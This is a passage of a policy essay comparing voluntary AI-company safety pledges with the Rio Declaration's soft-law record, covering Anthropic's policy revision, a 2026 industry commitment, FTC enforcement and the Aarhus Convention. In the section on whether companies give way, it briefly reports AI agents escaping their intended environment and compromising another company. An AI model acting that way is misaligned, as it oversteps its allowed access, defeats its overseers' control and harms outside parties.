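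Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes this argument. In earlier versions, the company had made a strong commitment to bring the risks of its own models down to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 replaced this with plans that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever others do, plus more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry that it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic attributed the change to a "collective action problem", reasoning that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace". Semafor reported that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

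Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen". It gave up the unconditional promise because it expected competition to make it too burdensome to keep. For the pessimists this is close to an ideal example, though it fits the case the model omits better than the model itself, since the company revised its pledge publicly rather than secretly breaking it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, concludes that honesty about such constraints is better than retaining commitments that a company would not follow in practice. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

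*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes how lower safety standards could spread from one company to others. Safety spending raises a company's costs, so when one company lowers its standards, its rivals have a market incentive to follow. The same incentive exists between countries. American companies and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

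Some evidence for this view is weaker than it looks. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), which argues that voluntary restraint is unstable when the winner takes all, cites the 2023 open letter that asked companies to pause AI development. Thousands of people signed it and no pause followed. But the companies had not promised to pause, so the episode shows little about whether companies keep pledges.

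The contrast with the environment is also one of degree. Fishing is an environmental problem in which restraint helps rivals, because other fleets can catch the fish that one fleet leaves in the sea. Downs and colleagues report that states often broke the rules of eleven international fisheries commissions. Rich countries could have monitored their fleets, but they saw little reason to make their own fishermen obey rules that others would probably break. Compliance improved after coastal states gained control of waters up to 200 miles from their shores, which made enforcement much easier. AI companies seem more like fishing fleets than like countries sharing the same air.

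Companies also have reasons to cooperate. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that one careless developer could ruin the whole industry, as the nuclear industry learned from the accident at Three Mile Island. Every company therefore has a stake in the others' safety, but each would also like the others to pay for it. The paper predicts that purely self-interested companies would take much less care than they should.

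Careful drafting might reduce the problem. *On Commitment Levels and Compliance Mechanisms* describes a school of thought in which states are more ingenious than Downs and colleagues suppose, and adjust a treaty's terms to make it both demanding and workable. Anthropic does something similar in an appendix to its policy, where it promises to follow its stricter recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. This removes the fear of being the only one to hold back, but it also makes checking more important, because Anthropic has to know what its competitors are doing.

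### Models change faster than reviews

Governments held the large reviews of the Rio promises five, ten and twenty years after the summit. On that timetable, the first review of the White House commitments of July 2023 would take place in July 2028. AI companies replace their leading models within months. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei, who runs Anthropic, compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a talking tree who needs a whole day to say hello. He writes that within four years AI models went from barely writing a sensible line of code to writing most of the big AI companies' software.

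Late reviews are a problem for environmental promises too, but a forest or a fish stock is usually still there to examine, and the same rule may still suit it. An AI company may have withdrawn the model before a review begins. If it released the weights publicly, it cannot get them back, so a review can lead to a penalty but cannot undo the mistake. The pledge may also be out of date by then. Even the study by Wang and colleagues, which needed no negotiations between governments, appeared two years after the first White House pledges and used evidence only up to the end of 2024.

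Speed also affects the sums in the illustration, because a company that expects its market to look quite different in a year may care much less about losses that far away. If *d* is 0.7 instead of 0.9, a review after one year only just deters the company, with an expected loss of 2.1, and a review after two years, with an expected loss of 1.47, does not.

On the other hand, each new model is a chance to check what the company has done, and AI reviewers don't have to wait as long as the UN did. Anthropic's policy commits it to publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. In the illustration, a review after six months would produce an expected loss of 2.85 if it were as likely as the others to expose a breach. That is doubtful for a report that a company writes about itself, although Anthropic says it aims to have outsiders review these reports.

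### Whether companies always give way

The premises do not establish that companies will abandon their pledges. Promises that require little may last indefinitely, and companies sometimes make real sacrifices without a legal order. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development after its AI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, another AI company.

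But the pause came after the harm had occurred and everyone knew about it. In the illustration's terms, *p* was close to 1 and *T* close to zero. According to Duball's summary, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months earlier, when the danger was still hypothetical. A safety pledge has to work at that earlier stage. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) also reports that a third-party review in 2026 found that leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols.

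Supporters of voluntary commitments can reply that a weak first text may lead to something stronger. Londono's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) calls the September agreement "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation. Two weeks before the companies signed it, Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026) described talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, came up with the idea, using the American securities industry's self-regulatory body as a model. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that self-regulation will need binding enforcement or federal oversight behind it.

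Many people inside the companies apparently agree that the companies need outside help. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. They would have had less reason to ask if they had expected each company to slow down on its own.

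## The case that AI pledges can do better

Defenders of voluntary commitments point to the advantages of soft law. Companies and governments can agree on a non-binding text quickly, and some will accept one even though they would refuse a treaty or a statute. They can promise more than they would if a court could enforce it, even while they know little about the risks, and they can revise the promise as they learn. Defenders also argue that AI companies are few, and that customers, staff, investors and regulators can all hurt one that breaks its word, whereas hardly anyone could hurt a government that ignored Agenda 21.

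The Rio promises had the same general advantages of soft law, and the results were still poor. The case that AI pledges would do better therefore has to rest mainly on how companies differ from governments.

### Why states choose soft law

*Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) sets out the best-known account of why states choose soft law, which the international relations scholars Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal gave in 2000. Abbott and Snidal place agreements on three scales: how binding they are, how precise, and how far they let a third party interpret and enforce them. An agreement becomes softer as it weakens on any of the three. This definition is wider than the usual legal one, since even a treaty can be soft if it is vague enough. The 1992 climate convention, for example, was binding but had no mandatory targets.

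On their account, states choose softer agreements for three main reasons:

- **Contracting costs** are the time and political effort it takes to reach a deal. They rise when there are many parties, the facts are uncertain, a legislature has to ratify the text or some parties gain much more than others. Governments also bargain harder over words that will bind them.
- **Sovereignty costs** are what a state gives up when an agreement limits its freedom to decide sensitive matters for itself.
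- **Uncertainty** makes a fixed rule risky. A government that doesn't know how a problem will develop may refuse to be stuck with a rule, but agree to try one that it can change.

Companies have no sovereignty, but they face a similar loss. If an outside body can legally stop a company from releasing a model, the company no longer controls a decision that may be worth billions of dollars.

According to *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026), soft law on AI has developed much faster than hard law, and one survey found more than 600 soft-law programmes. But many of these overlap or compete, and with so many to choose from, a company can endorse the ones it finds easiest.

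There is also some evidence that soft law attracts parties reluctant to accept binding requirements. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which had placed requirements on developers. In June 2026 he signed an order creating a voluntary review of the most capable models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

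A signature is worth little if the company doesn't keep its promise. Three Chinese companies joined the Seoul commitments, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that none of them had published the safety framework they promised. In all, eight of the 20 signatories had not published one. Defenders can answer that twelve companies with frameworks are better than a treaty nobody would sign, although some of the twelve might have written a framework without the pledge.

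Governments may also have less admirable reasons for preferring informal arrangements. Roger (2016) argues in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations* that such arrangements often let officials keep their autonomy and help politicians get around opponents at home. A president who asks companies for a pledge avoids a fight in Congress over a bill, which would explain choosing a pledge even if a law would work better.

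### Promising more and delivering part of it

One advantage that defenders claim for soft law, according to Shaffer and Pollack, is that states may promise deeper cooperation if they don't have to worry about enforcement. But Downs and colleagues argued that deeper agreements need stronger penalties. Both could be right if states promise more without enforcement but need penalties to make them keep those promises.

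Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI company uses 2% of its computing power for safety research. It would accept a law requiring 4%, but would voluntarily pledge 10%. Obeying the law would add two percentage points, while keeping the pledge would add eight. The pledge therefore does more than the law if the company delivers over a quarter of the promised increase. At 5%, for example, the company would fall far short of its pledge but still exceed the legal requirement.

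In general, if a law would add *h* and a pledge promises to add *s*, the pledge does better when the company delivers a fraction *k* of the promised increase such that

*k* × *s* > *h*

The Seoul promise to hold back a model whose risks are too high may be an example of a large *s*. Few companies seem likely to let a court enforce it.

But a large *s* may come with a small *k*. The legal scholar Andrew Guzman, whom Shaffer and Pollack cite, argues that states choose soft law to reduce the damage to their reputations if they later violate it. A company that promises a lot because breaking the promise would do little damage to its reputation will probably deliver less of what it promised. If *k* falls to 0.2 in the example, the company spends only 3.6% on safety research, and the law would have been better.

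Penalties may, however, drive out cooperation that parties would otherwise sustain by themselves. Scott and Stephan explore this possibility in *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, drawing on studies of contracts between individuals that provide some evidence of it. Wang and colleagues make the related point that voluntary measures let AI companies try different approaches and pursue goals other than reducing their legal risk. A company under a statute may just ask its lawyers for the least it has to do. Nobody has shown that these effects are large enough among AI companies to outweigh the benefits of enforcement.

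### Few companies, with named leaders

More than 178 governments adopted Agenda 21, while 20 companies have made the Seoul commitments and six signed the Joint Commitment of September 2026. Six companies can all negotiate directly with one another, and each can monitor the other five.

The people who signed the Joint Commitment also have the power to carry out much of it. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that the heads of all six companies, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, signed personally. These executives have far more say over what their companies spend and release than the environment ministers at the Commission on Sustainable Development had over their countries' budgets.

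The text also divides up the work within each company, in four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor models during training and use, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and hacking by the models themselves.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
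4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure the company acts on them.

If a safety control at an AI company fails, a journalist or a senator can ask which of the people responsible for it knew about the failure, but there was nobody to ask when a government did nothing about the Rio Declaration's polluter-pays principle.

The companies have since accepted deadlines as well. Trump's AI task force met them on 3 December 2026 to set dates, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026). The companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). This took about nine weeks from the signing,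 whereas governments waited five years for their first major review of Agenda 21.

A small group helps only if it includes the most important developers. Amazon and Microsoft joined the White House commitments in 2023 but were not among the six in 2026, and neither was any Chinese company. Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai were the Chinese companies that joined the Seoul commitments; DeepSeek did not. Defenders can reply that new dangers tend to appear first in the most capable models, so covering the leading companies is useful even if others catch up later, though this argument holds only while those companies stay ahead.

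Competition limits what AI companies could promise even if all of them joined. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models the Joint Commitment as part of a race between AI companies. In the model, audits can lower risk by getting companies to put more effort into safety. But if audits instead make safety research more productive, companies respond to the lower risk by racing faster, which cancels 26–34% of the gain. Most of the benefit survives, but a voluntary pledge to slow down would not hold. The case for AI pledges is therefore stronger for testing and auditing models than for holding them back.

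### Who can punish a company

Several signatories and officials defended the Joint Commitment as a way to earn trust. Zuckerberg stressed the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, quotes Huang as saying, "Safety is how trust is earned." Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", and David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, said they were "accepting responsibility". Amodei was more reserved and called the text only "a start".

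The argument makes commercial sense. A company that sells AI to banks or hospitals will lose business if buyers stop trusting it. Its staff can also leave for a competitor or speak out, as employees did when they appealed to the US government in July 2026.

Investors are less dependable allies. Basu reports that OpenAI said it would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests that safety can affect a company's finances. But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Investors who pay that much expect rapid growth and may be quicker to punish a company for falling behind than for breaking a safety pledge.

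Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the White House commitments, and the top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. This fits the argument about outside pressure, because these companies are well known and closely watched. But they are also among the richest and can afford larger safety teams, so the result doesn't show that scrutiny caused their higher scores.

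### Whether consumer-protection law applies

US regulators can act against companies that break certain voluntary promises. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Four days after the White House announced the first AI commitments, the law firm Kelley Drye published *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t “Just Voluntary”* (2023), which argues that the FTC could enforce the commitments.

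A company that tells consumers it will do something and then doesn't do it may have deceived them. This applies to statements in blog posts and at public events as well as in contracts, even if the company was free to say nothing. The FTC has brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two programmes for transferring Europeans' personal data to the United States. It has also challenged companies' claims to follow self-regulatory principles on advertising. The agency considers a statement's overall impression on a reasonable consumer, so vague wording is only a partial defence.

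According to *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), the FTC also does not have to prove that a company intended to deceive or actually deceived anyone. It only has to show that the company's claims are misleading. Every state also has its own consumer-protection statute, and *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024) predicts that state attorneys general will become more important enforcers while the FTC's priorities under the second Trump administration are uncertain.

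Kelley Drye thought some of the White House commitments were specific enough to enforce immediately, including those to test models and to report what they can and cannot do. A regulator could also argue that the Joint Commitment contains a promise to consumers. Martin criticised its hedged wording, but the companies also wrote that "each of our companies are committed to doing this" and that the four layers would give customers confidence in the technology.

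Such a case would still be hard to win. The precedents Kelley Drye cites are about privacy and advertising, not the safety of AI models. The FTC's policy on deception also requires a claim to be *material*, meaning likely to affect consumers' choices. A company could argue that few people pick a chatbot because its developer tested whether it could help with biological weapons.

The FTC may not want to bring one, either. MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises* reports that the agency has warned AI companies to keep their privacy promises because there is "no AI exemption from the laws on the books". In 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement on deception by AI companies, but it concerned companies that secretly steer their models' answers for ideological reasons. The statement does show that the agency applies the law to AI companies' explicit and implied claims to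 consumers.

The law on deception also does little about weak promises. A company that openly drops a pledge before acting against it has probably deceived nobody, and the law can't hold companies to pledges they never made. Strict enforcement could even encourage companies to promise less. Still, the Rio promises had no equivalent legal check, because no agency could take a government to court for exaggerating its progress on Agenda 21.

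### Promises that companies can rewrite

The freedom to revise a pledge can be useful. For example, within about two months of the first White House commitments, officials had changed the wording on which models the commitments covered, so that it also applied to new signatories that were behind the leading companies. Legislators would probably have taken much longer to amend a statute.

The same freedom lets a company weaken a promise that has become inconvenient. As *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out, AI companies write their own commitments, define the risks, choose how to evaluate them and interpret the results. The voluntary commitments give nobody else the power to make a company delay or withdraw a model.

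Defenders can reply that a public revision at least lets outsiders judge and criticise the company's reasons, even if they can't stop the change. A company that has learned one of its tests is unreliable can publish the results that show it. If it has instead found the promise too burdensome, it will have to give a different kind of reason, as Anthropic did when it cited its competitors in February 2026.

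A pledge can also help companies and politicians put off regulation. Basu says the Joint Commitment made self-regulation Washington's response to a series of AI safety failures. The text mentions legislation only as something that "may make sense" over time. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company appear to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing.

Shaffer and Pollack show that actors who dislike an existing hard law sometimes promote soft law, meaning a non-binding text, to undermine it. The FTC's proposed policy statement fits this description, although their examples are international and the statement is not a company pledge. In it, the agency argues that federal law overrides Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act to the extent that the two conflict.

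A pledge can delay regulation only if regulation was coming. After Trump revoked Biden's AI order, new models may have had no review at all without a voluntary one. Abbott and Snidal also write that soft law is sometimes "a way station to harder legalization", and legislators have turned some AI pledges into statutes.

### Evidence that would count against the defenders

The deadline of 31 December 2026 is an early test of the claim about outside pressure. If a company misses it and suffers no consequences from customers, staff, investors or regulators, the claim will look weak. If all six companies hire auditors on time, that will only modestly support the claim, because hiring an auditor costs little compared with delaying a model. A better test will come when an auditor finds a serious fault in a model that is ready for release while competitors are about to launch theirs. If companies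 usually release such models anyway, the defenders are wrong about the promises that matter most.

Researchers could also compare the signatories of the Joint Commitment with similar companies that did not sign, such as Amazon and Microsoft, although both had made earlier safety pledges. If the non-signatories' testing and auditing improve just as much, the Joint Commitment probably added little. Researchers could examine how companies revise their promises, too. If companies loosen them much more often than they tighten them, and mostly cite competition as the reason, they are not using their flexibility to learn.

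Evidence that lawmakers repeatedly dropped strong AI bills because companies had already made pledges could hurt the defenders' case more than any of this. The pledges could then have reduced safety even if every company kept its word.

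## How some Rio principles became law and others did not

Defenders of soft law often describe it as a first step toward hard law. If the Rio Declaration worked that way, its effects should appear in treaties, statutes and court rulings, and then in what people did because of them. Dodds and colleagues, who graded the principles, thought that Principles 5, 10, 15, 17 and 24 had gone furthest into law. They used a loose standard, since their main example for Principle 5, on poverty, is the Millennium Development Goals, which are not law either. They also found that many principles had entered law without changing much in practice.

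Four of the principles cover most of the range of legal outcomes. Principle 10, on public participation, became the basis of two treaties. Principle 17, on impact assessment, is an ordinary part of planning law in many countries. Courts often cite Principle 15, on precaution, but governments still disagree about what it requires. Principle 8, on consumption, led to almost no law.

### Principle 10 and the Aarhus Convention

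In 1998 a group of mostly European governments turned Principle 10's promises on information, participation and access to the courts into a treaty, the Aarhus Convention. It now has 48 parties (Day, *UK defies Aarhus Convention compliance*). Latin American and Caribbean governments adopted a similar treaty, the Escazú Agreement, in 2018, and it came into force in 2021. The Council of the EU (2025) nevertheless calls the Aarhus Convention the only binding international instrument that gives the public broad rights of this kind.

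The unusual thing about Aarhus is that members of the public can file a complaint against a government. Complaints go to a compliance committee of nine experts, who serve as individuals and do not represent their countries. The process goes roughly like this:

1. A member of the public, a campaign group or another government sends in a complaint, and the committee decides whether to admit it.
2. The complainant and the government put their cases in writing and usually at a hearing.
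3. The committee publishes findings on whether the government broke the convention, and recommends changes.
4. Every four years the governments hold a Meeting of the Parties, where they decide whether to endorse the findings.
5. The committee checks on progress and takes comments from the complainants.

The findings are not binding, but the legal scholars Barritt and Leino-Sandberg explain that once the parties endorse them, the findings represent the parties' agreed reading of the treaty and become relevant to how others should interpret it.

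Governments do sometimes change their laws in response. In 2008 the committee received a complaint about the EU's compliance, according to WiredGov. The committee criticised the EU's rules on access to justice, but the EU did not amend them until 2021. *2025 Aarhus Meeting of the Parties* (Bechtel, 2025) calls the committee "arguably the most effective compliance mechanism" of its kind, though overburdened. Bechtel is a lawyer at ClientEarth, an environmental law charity that brings complaints to the committee.

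### The cost of suing in the United Kingdom

In British courts the loser normally pays the winner's legal costs, so someone who challenges a public authority over the environment risks a large bill on top of their own costs. The convention requires such proceedings to be fair and "not prohibitively expensive", and from 2008 several groups complained that the UK was not meeting this requirement.

ClientEarth and the Marine Conservation Society made the best-known complaint. The society had tried and failed to hold regulators and the Port of Tyne Authority to account for dumping 66,000 tonnes of "highly toxic" dredged material, according to FiskerForum's *MCS wins David Goliath legal battle at United Nations*, which carries the society's own account. A residents' association made another complaint after a court dismissed its case and ordered it to pay nearly £40,000. The committee found against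 the UK in both. RELX's *Aarhus Convention* reports that, in the residents' case, the committee decided that the sum made the lawsuit prohibitively expensive and that the court had allocated the costs unfairly.

In 2013, after the final findings on the Port of Tyne, England and Wales capped what a losing claimant has to pay the other side. This was a real change, but smaller than the "root and branch change" that the UK Human Rights Blog (2010) had thought might follow. The cap is still £5,000 for an individual and £10,000 for an organisation, according to EconoTimes' *UK Sets 2027 Deadline for Environmental Legal-Cost Rule Changes*, although a court can vary or remove it. An association facing a £40,000 bill would now usually owe about £10,000.

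The committee deserves only part of the credit. In 2011 the European Commission took the UK to the EU's court over the same costs rules. Leigh Day's *Is the Aarhus costs regime EU law compliant?* says the UK "almost comprehensively lost" in February 2014. The government then began to review the caps, according to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee's *First progress review on V/9n UK*. The Commission was enforcing directives that had written the Aarhus rules into EU law, so the court could issue a binding judgment against the UK.

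The UK still doesn't fully comply. The barristers' chambers No5 (2026) reports that the Meetings of the Parties in 2017 and 2021 both recorded that costs remained too high in nuisance cases, which are lawsuits over things like pollution from neighbouring land. At the next meeting, in November 2025, the UK, which had by then left the EU, refused to endorse the committee's findings on the cost of suing and on its failure to consult the public about draft environmental legislation. It had first asked the parties to postpone the findings on every country until 2029. Barritt and Leino-Sandberg report that the UK thought endorsement would amount to "constitutional upheaval". According to Landmark Chambers' *The Meeting of the Parties*, the other governments agreed to postpone endorsing the UK findings for four years.

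The committee itself came under pressure at that meeting. The EU nominated a European Commission official to the committee and withdrew the nomination only after the chair threatened to resign. The convention's trust fund had $20,000 left for 2026.

The UK government now plans to change the caps by the end of 2027. A task force it commissioned recommended raising them with inflation and doubling them at each stage of a challenge, because low caps might encourage hopeless claims and delay development. The government says it will keep to its Aarhus obligations.

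So the UK has not fully complied for more than fifteen years. The convention has probably still been effective, because claimants risk much less than they did in 2008. Whether it has also protected the environment depends on whether people have won cases they would otherwise have been afraid to bring, and that is much harder to establish.

### Principle 17 and impact assessment

An environmental impact assessment is a study of a proposed project's likely effects on its surroundings, which officials must consider before approving the project. Dodds and colleagues cite it as an example of how to apply soft law "in a very practical way". Principle 17 called for assessment as a "national instrument", and governments could add it to their existing planning procedures.

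Judges have since made environmental impact assessment a duty between states as well, a history the International Court of Justice traces in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. In 2010, the Court ruled on a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills on a shared river. It held that international law may now require an assessment when an industrial project could seriously harm another country. In 2015 it extended the duty to other kinds of activity. The 2025 opinion treated these rulings as part of a more general duty to assess environmental risks, and considered it important for all states to assess particularly significant projects that would add to greenhouse gas emissions.

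But the Court lets each state decide what an assessment should contain, based on the project's size and likely harm. This makes the duty easier to accept but also allows the "tick box" assessments that Dodds and colleagues complained about.

National courts can be stricter. In the 2024 *Finch* case, the UK Supreme Court ruled that the assessment for an oil project in Surrey had to count emissions from burning the oil as well as extracting it. The ruling gave campaigners a new ground for challenging fossil fuel projects, but winning such a challenge does not necessarily stop the project. A court quashed the approval of the Jackdaw gas field in the North Sea over its environmental impact, but the government later approved drilling, according to Law360's *Jackdaw Gas Field Gets Greenlight After Emissions Challenge*.

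Impact assessment makes officials consider a project's harm before they decide, but they can still accept it. Jackdaw is only one case, and a list of approved projects would understate what assessments achieve, because a developer who expects a bad assessment may move a road away from a wetland before applying, or never apply. If assessments led developers to abandon ten of a hundred projects and officials approved the other ninety, the approval rate would be 100%, even though assessment had prevented ten projects.

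### Principle 15 and the 2025 climate opinion

Many treaties include precaution, and courts in many countries have applied it, but its legal status is less settled than that of impact assessment. Dodds and colleagues report that trade rules overrode precaution in some early World Trade Organization cases, although most states have since moved away from that approach. Governments still argue about precaution when the possible harm is uncertain and caution would be expensive, as with genetically modified crops and climate change.

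In its 2025 opinion, the International Court of Justice quoted Principle 15 and held that precaution is a guiding principle for interpreting the climate treaties. But it also held that the treaties' guiding principles "do not constitute standalone obligations" within them.

Precaution has more force through an older rule, the duty under customary law to prevent significant harm to the environment. States must act with *due diligence*, which requires them to use all the means reasonably available to them but not to succeed. The Court agreed with an international tribunal on the law of the sea, which wrote in 2011 that a state falls short of due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". A government therefore can't defend inaction simply by arguing that the science is incomplete. But it would have broken the duty to prevent harm, and precaution would help determine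 how much care that duty required.

The Court declared that the duty to cooperate on protecting the environment is a customary rule, citing Principle 7 of the Rio Declaration among its examples. It did not go as far as declaring precaution a customary rule in its own right. It wrote of the "precautionary approach or principle", which avoids a long dispute over whether precaution is a flexible approach or a principle with legal force. The opinion is advisory, so it does not itself bind any state, although governments and other courts are likely to give it considerable weight.

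The Court also said that the standards for judging a state's diligence can come from non-binding norms as well as binding ones. So a voluntary text can acquire some legal significance without any legislature adopting it, if judges use it to decide what a careful government would have done.

Some governments also asked the Court to apply the polluter-pays principle, Principle 16 of the Declaration. The Court refused because the climate treaties don't contain it and states have not accepted that it applies directly between them unless a treaty specifies it. It called Principle 16 a "recommendation", which states had followed in some treaties and national laws, mostly by making companies liable for particular hazardous activities.

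### Principle 8 and consumption

Principle 8 says states "should reduce and eliminate unsustainable patterns of production and consumption". The wording is ambitious, but it doesn't specify which patterns are unsustainable or how governments should reduce them. Dodds and colleagues found very few national policies to change consumption. By their figures, people in North America used about 90 kilograms of natural resources each per day, compared with 45 in Europe and 10 in Africa. The world's ecological footprint, a measure of human demand on nature, had grown by more than a third since 1992.

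The UN Centre on Transnational Corporations proposed an extra chapter of Agenda 21 on the role of large companies. Governments rejected it, and within two years the UN had closed the Centre and moved its work elsewhere. Campaigners tried again at Johannesburg in 2002 and got a call for more voluntary action. They then turned to the International Organization for Standardization, a body that writes technical standards, which published guidance on social responsibility in 2010. Governments made responsible consumption and production one of the Sustainable Development Goals in 2015, but those goals are also voluntary.

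A government that wanted to avoid cutting consumption could also answer Principle 8 by quoting Principle 12, which promotes economic growth and open trade.

States can restrict consumption when they agree on what to restrict. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, they committed to phasing out specific chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and Dodds and colleagues identify ozone as the part of Agenda 21's atmosphere chapter that has seen progress. But the treaty predates the Rio conference by five years.

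### What the Declaration added

Many of these norms were older than the Declaration. The United States had required impact assessments since 1970, and the European Community had required them since 1988 under a 1985 directive. In 1991, governments signed a treaty on assessing cross-border projects. Ministers from North Sea countries had accepted a version of precaution in 1987, and the European Community passed a directive on access to environmental information in 1990. The duty to prevent cross-border harm goes back further, to an arbitration between the United States and Canada over smelter fumes, which ended in 1941.

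Negotiators adopted the climate convention in May 1992, a month before the Rio summit, so its clause on precaution is not an early success for the Declaration, even though it is very similar to Principle 15. The convention is binding, but its wording is softer in one respect. Lack of certainty "should not" be a reason to delay under the convention, whereas it "shall not" be one under the Declaration.

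The Declaration contributed most clearly through Principle 10, which brought information, participation and access to justice together in a single text that governments from every region had accepted. Its link to Escazú is particularly direct, because the Escazú negotiations grew out of a declaration on applying Principle 10 that a group of Latin American and Caribbean governments made at the Rio+20 conference in 2012. Principle 10 also influenced countries outside the Aarhus Convention, some of which, according to Dodds and colleagues, used the convention as a model when they set up environmental courts.

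The Declaration gave precaution a standard wording that judges could quote, as the International Court of Justice did. This probably helped, though precaution was already spreading and might have reached the courts without it. The Declaration made the least difference to impact assessment, at least in the United States and Western Europe, where assessments were already compulsory. It may have mattered more in countries that had no such law in 1992, but foreign lenders and the example of their neighbours also encouraged them to adopt one.

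### Why only some principles became law

At least four things might separate the principles that became law from those that did not. The table gives a rough judgement of each.

| | Principle 10: participation | Principle 17: assessment | Principle 15: precaution | Principle 8: consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined procedure | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Body willing to adopt it | UN's regional commission for Europe; later its Latin American counterpart | Legislatures and planning authorities | Treaty negotiators and courts | None with power to act |
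| Organised users | Campaign groups and their lawyers | Residents and campaign groups | Campaign groups and some governments | Campaign groups, but with no right to invoke |
| Cost to powerful interests | Low at first | Fairly low | Varies with the case | High |

A defined procedure seems to help a principle become law, but it can't be essential, since precaution entered treaties without one. The lack of a procedure may still partly explain why precaution has mostly remained a guide to interpreting other rules.

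The presence of a willing body fits all four cases, but this explanation is nearly circular because the best evidence that a body was willing is that it adopted the principle. Principle 8 is a less circular test. A UN body wanted to take up part of the subject, and governments turned it down. This suggests that a body's willingness isn't enough when governments oppose its plans.

Organised users mattered for Principle 10. Blackmore, in *Recent Decisions by the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee*, counts 78 complaints from the public between 2004 and 2012. Only one of the 22 that arrived by the end of 2007 concerned the UK, compared with 22 of the 56 after that. The UK's share rose because British groups had learned to use the committee, not because the UK had suddenly become far worse than other countries. A coalition of these groups, CAJE, wrote to the committee in support of several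 complaints about costs. Robert Latimer, one of the complainants in the Port of Tyne case, sent it comments on four days in January 2015, more than six years after the complaint. However, these users organised partly because the procedure existed. Campaigners cared about consumption too, but Principle 8 gave them nothing to take to a court or a committee.

The explanation that fits best is how much each principle would cost powerful interests. Principle 8 threatened the sales of many companies and the habits of their customers. Impact assessment adds paperwork and delay but leaves governments free to approve the project. Cost also explains differences within a single principle. Precaution is widely accepted in general, but governments resist it where it would block a profitable crop or require deep cuts in emissions. If this is right, AI pledges to test models are more likely to become law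 than pledges to withhold them.

The evidence for this ranking is thin because only precaution helps much in telling the explanations apart. Principles 10 and 17 had nearly everything in their favour, and Principle 8 had almost nothing. Polluter pays (Principle 16) is a useful extra case, since it would be costly for industry and the Court declined to apply it. But it is also among the vaguest principles in the Declaration. Negotiators may have made it vague because it would be costly, in which case a missing procedure and powerful opposition are partly the same explanation.

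Laws can also become a burden to governments after they are in place. Signing Aarhus in 1998 put little burden on the UK government, but once people could afford to sue, they could hold up housing, transport and energy projects, and the government began looking for ways to limit repeated challenges. This is one way a principle can become law without changing much in practice. Governments accept a right that few people can use, then resist when more people start using it. In *Is UK democracy working in the face of the climate emergency?* (2026), ClientEarth describes a similar risk with the UK's post-Brexit laws, which set ambitious duties on climate and biodiversity that the UK may not carry out effectively. ClientEarth regularly takes governments to court and is not neutral, but its warning is close to what Dodds and colleagues found fourteen years earlier.

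## Whether legal force or the design of the review matters more

The Rio Declaration's non-binding status is a weak explanation for how little it achieved. If it were the reason, treaties should do better and other non-binding declarations should do about as badly, but neither prediction holds up well. The main alternative explanation, that Rio lacked a proper review, also has problems, because some promises with precise targets and regular reviews failed too.

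### Form, depth and review

Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, distinguishes three properties of agreements. The first is legal form, meaning whether the parties negotiated the text as binding. The second is depth, or how much change the agreement demands. The third is how the agreement is monitored and enforced. Some agreements set up institutions to monitor the parties and punish violations, while others have no review at all.

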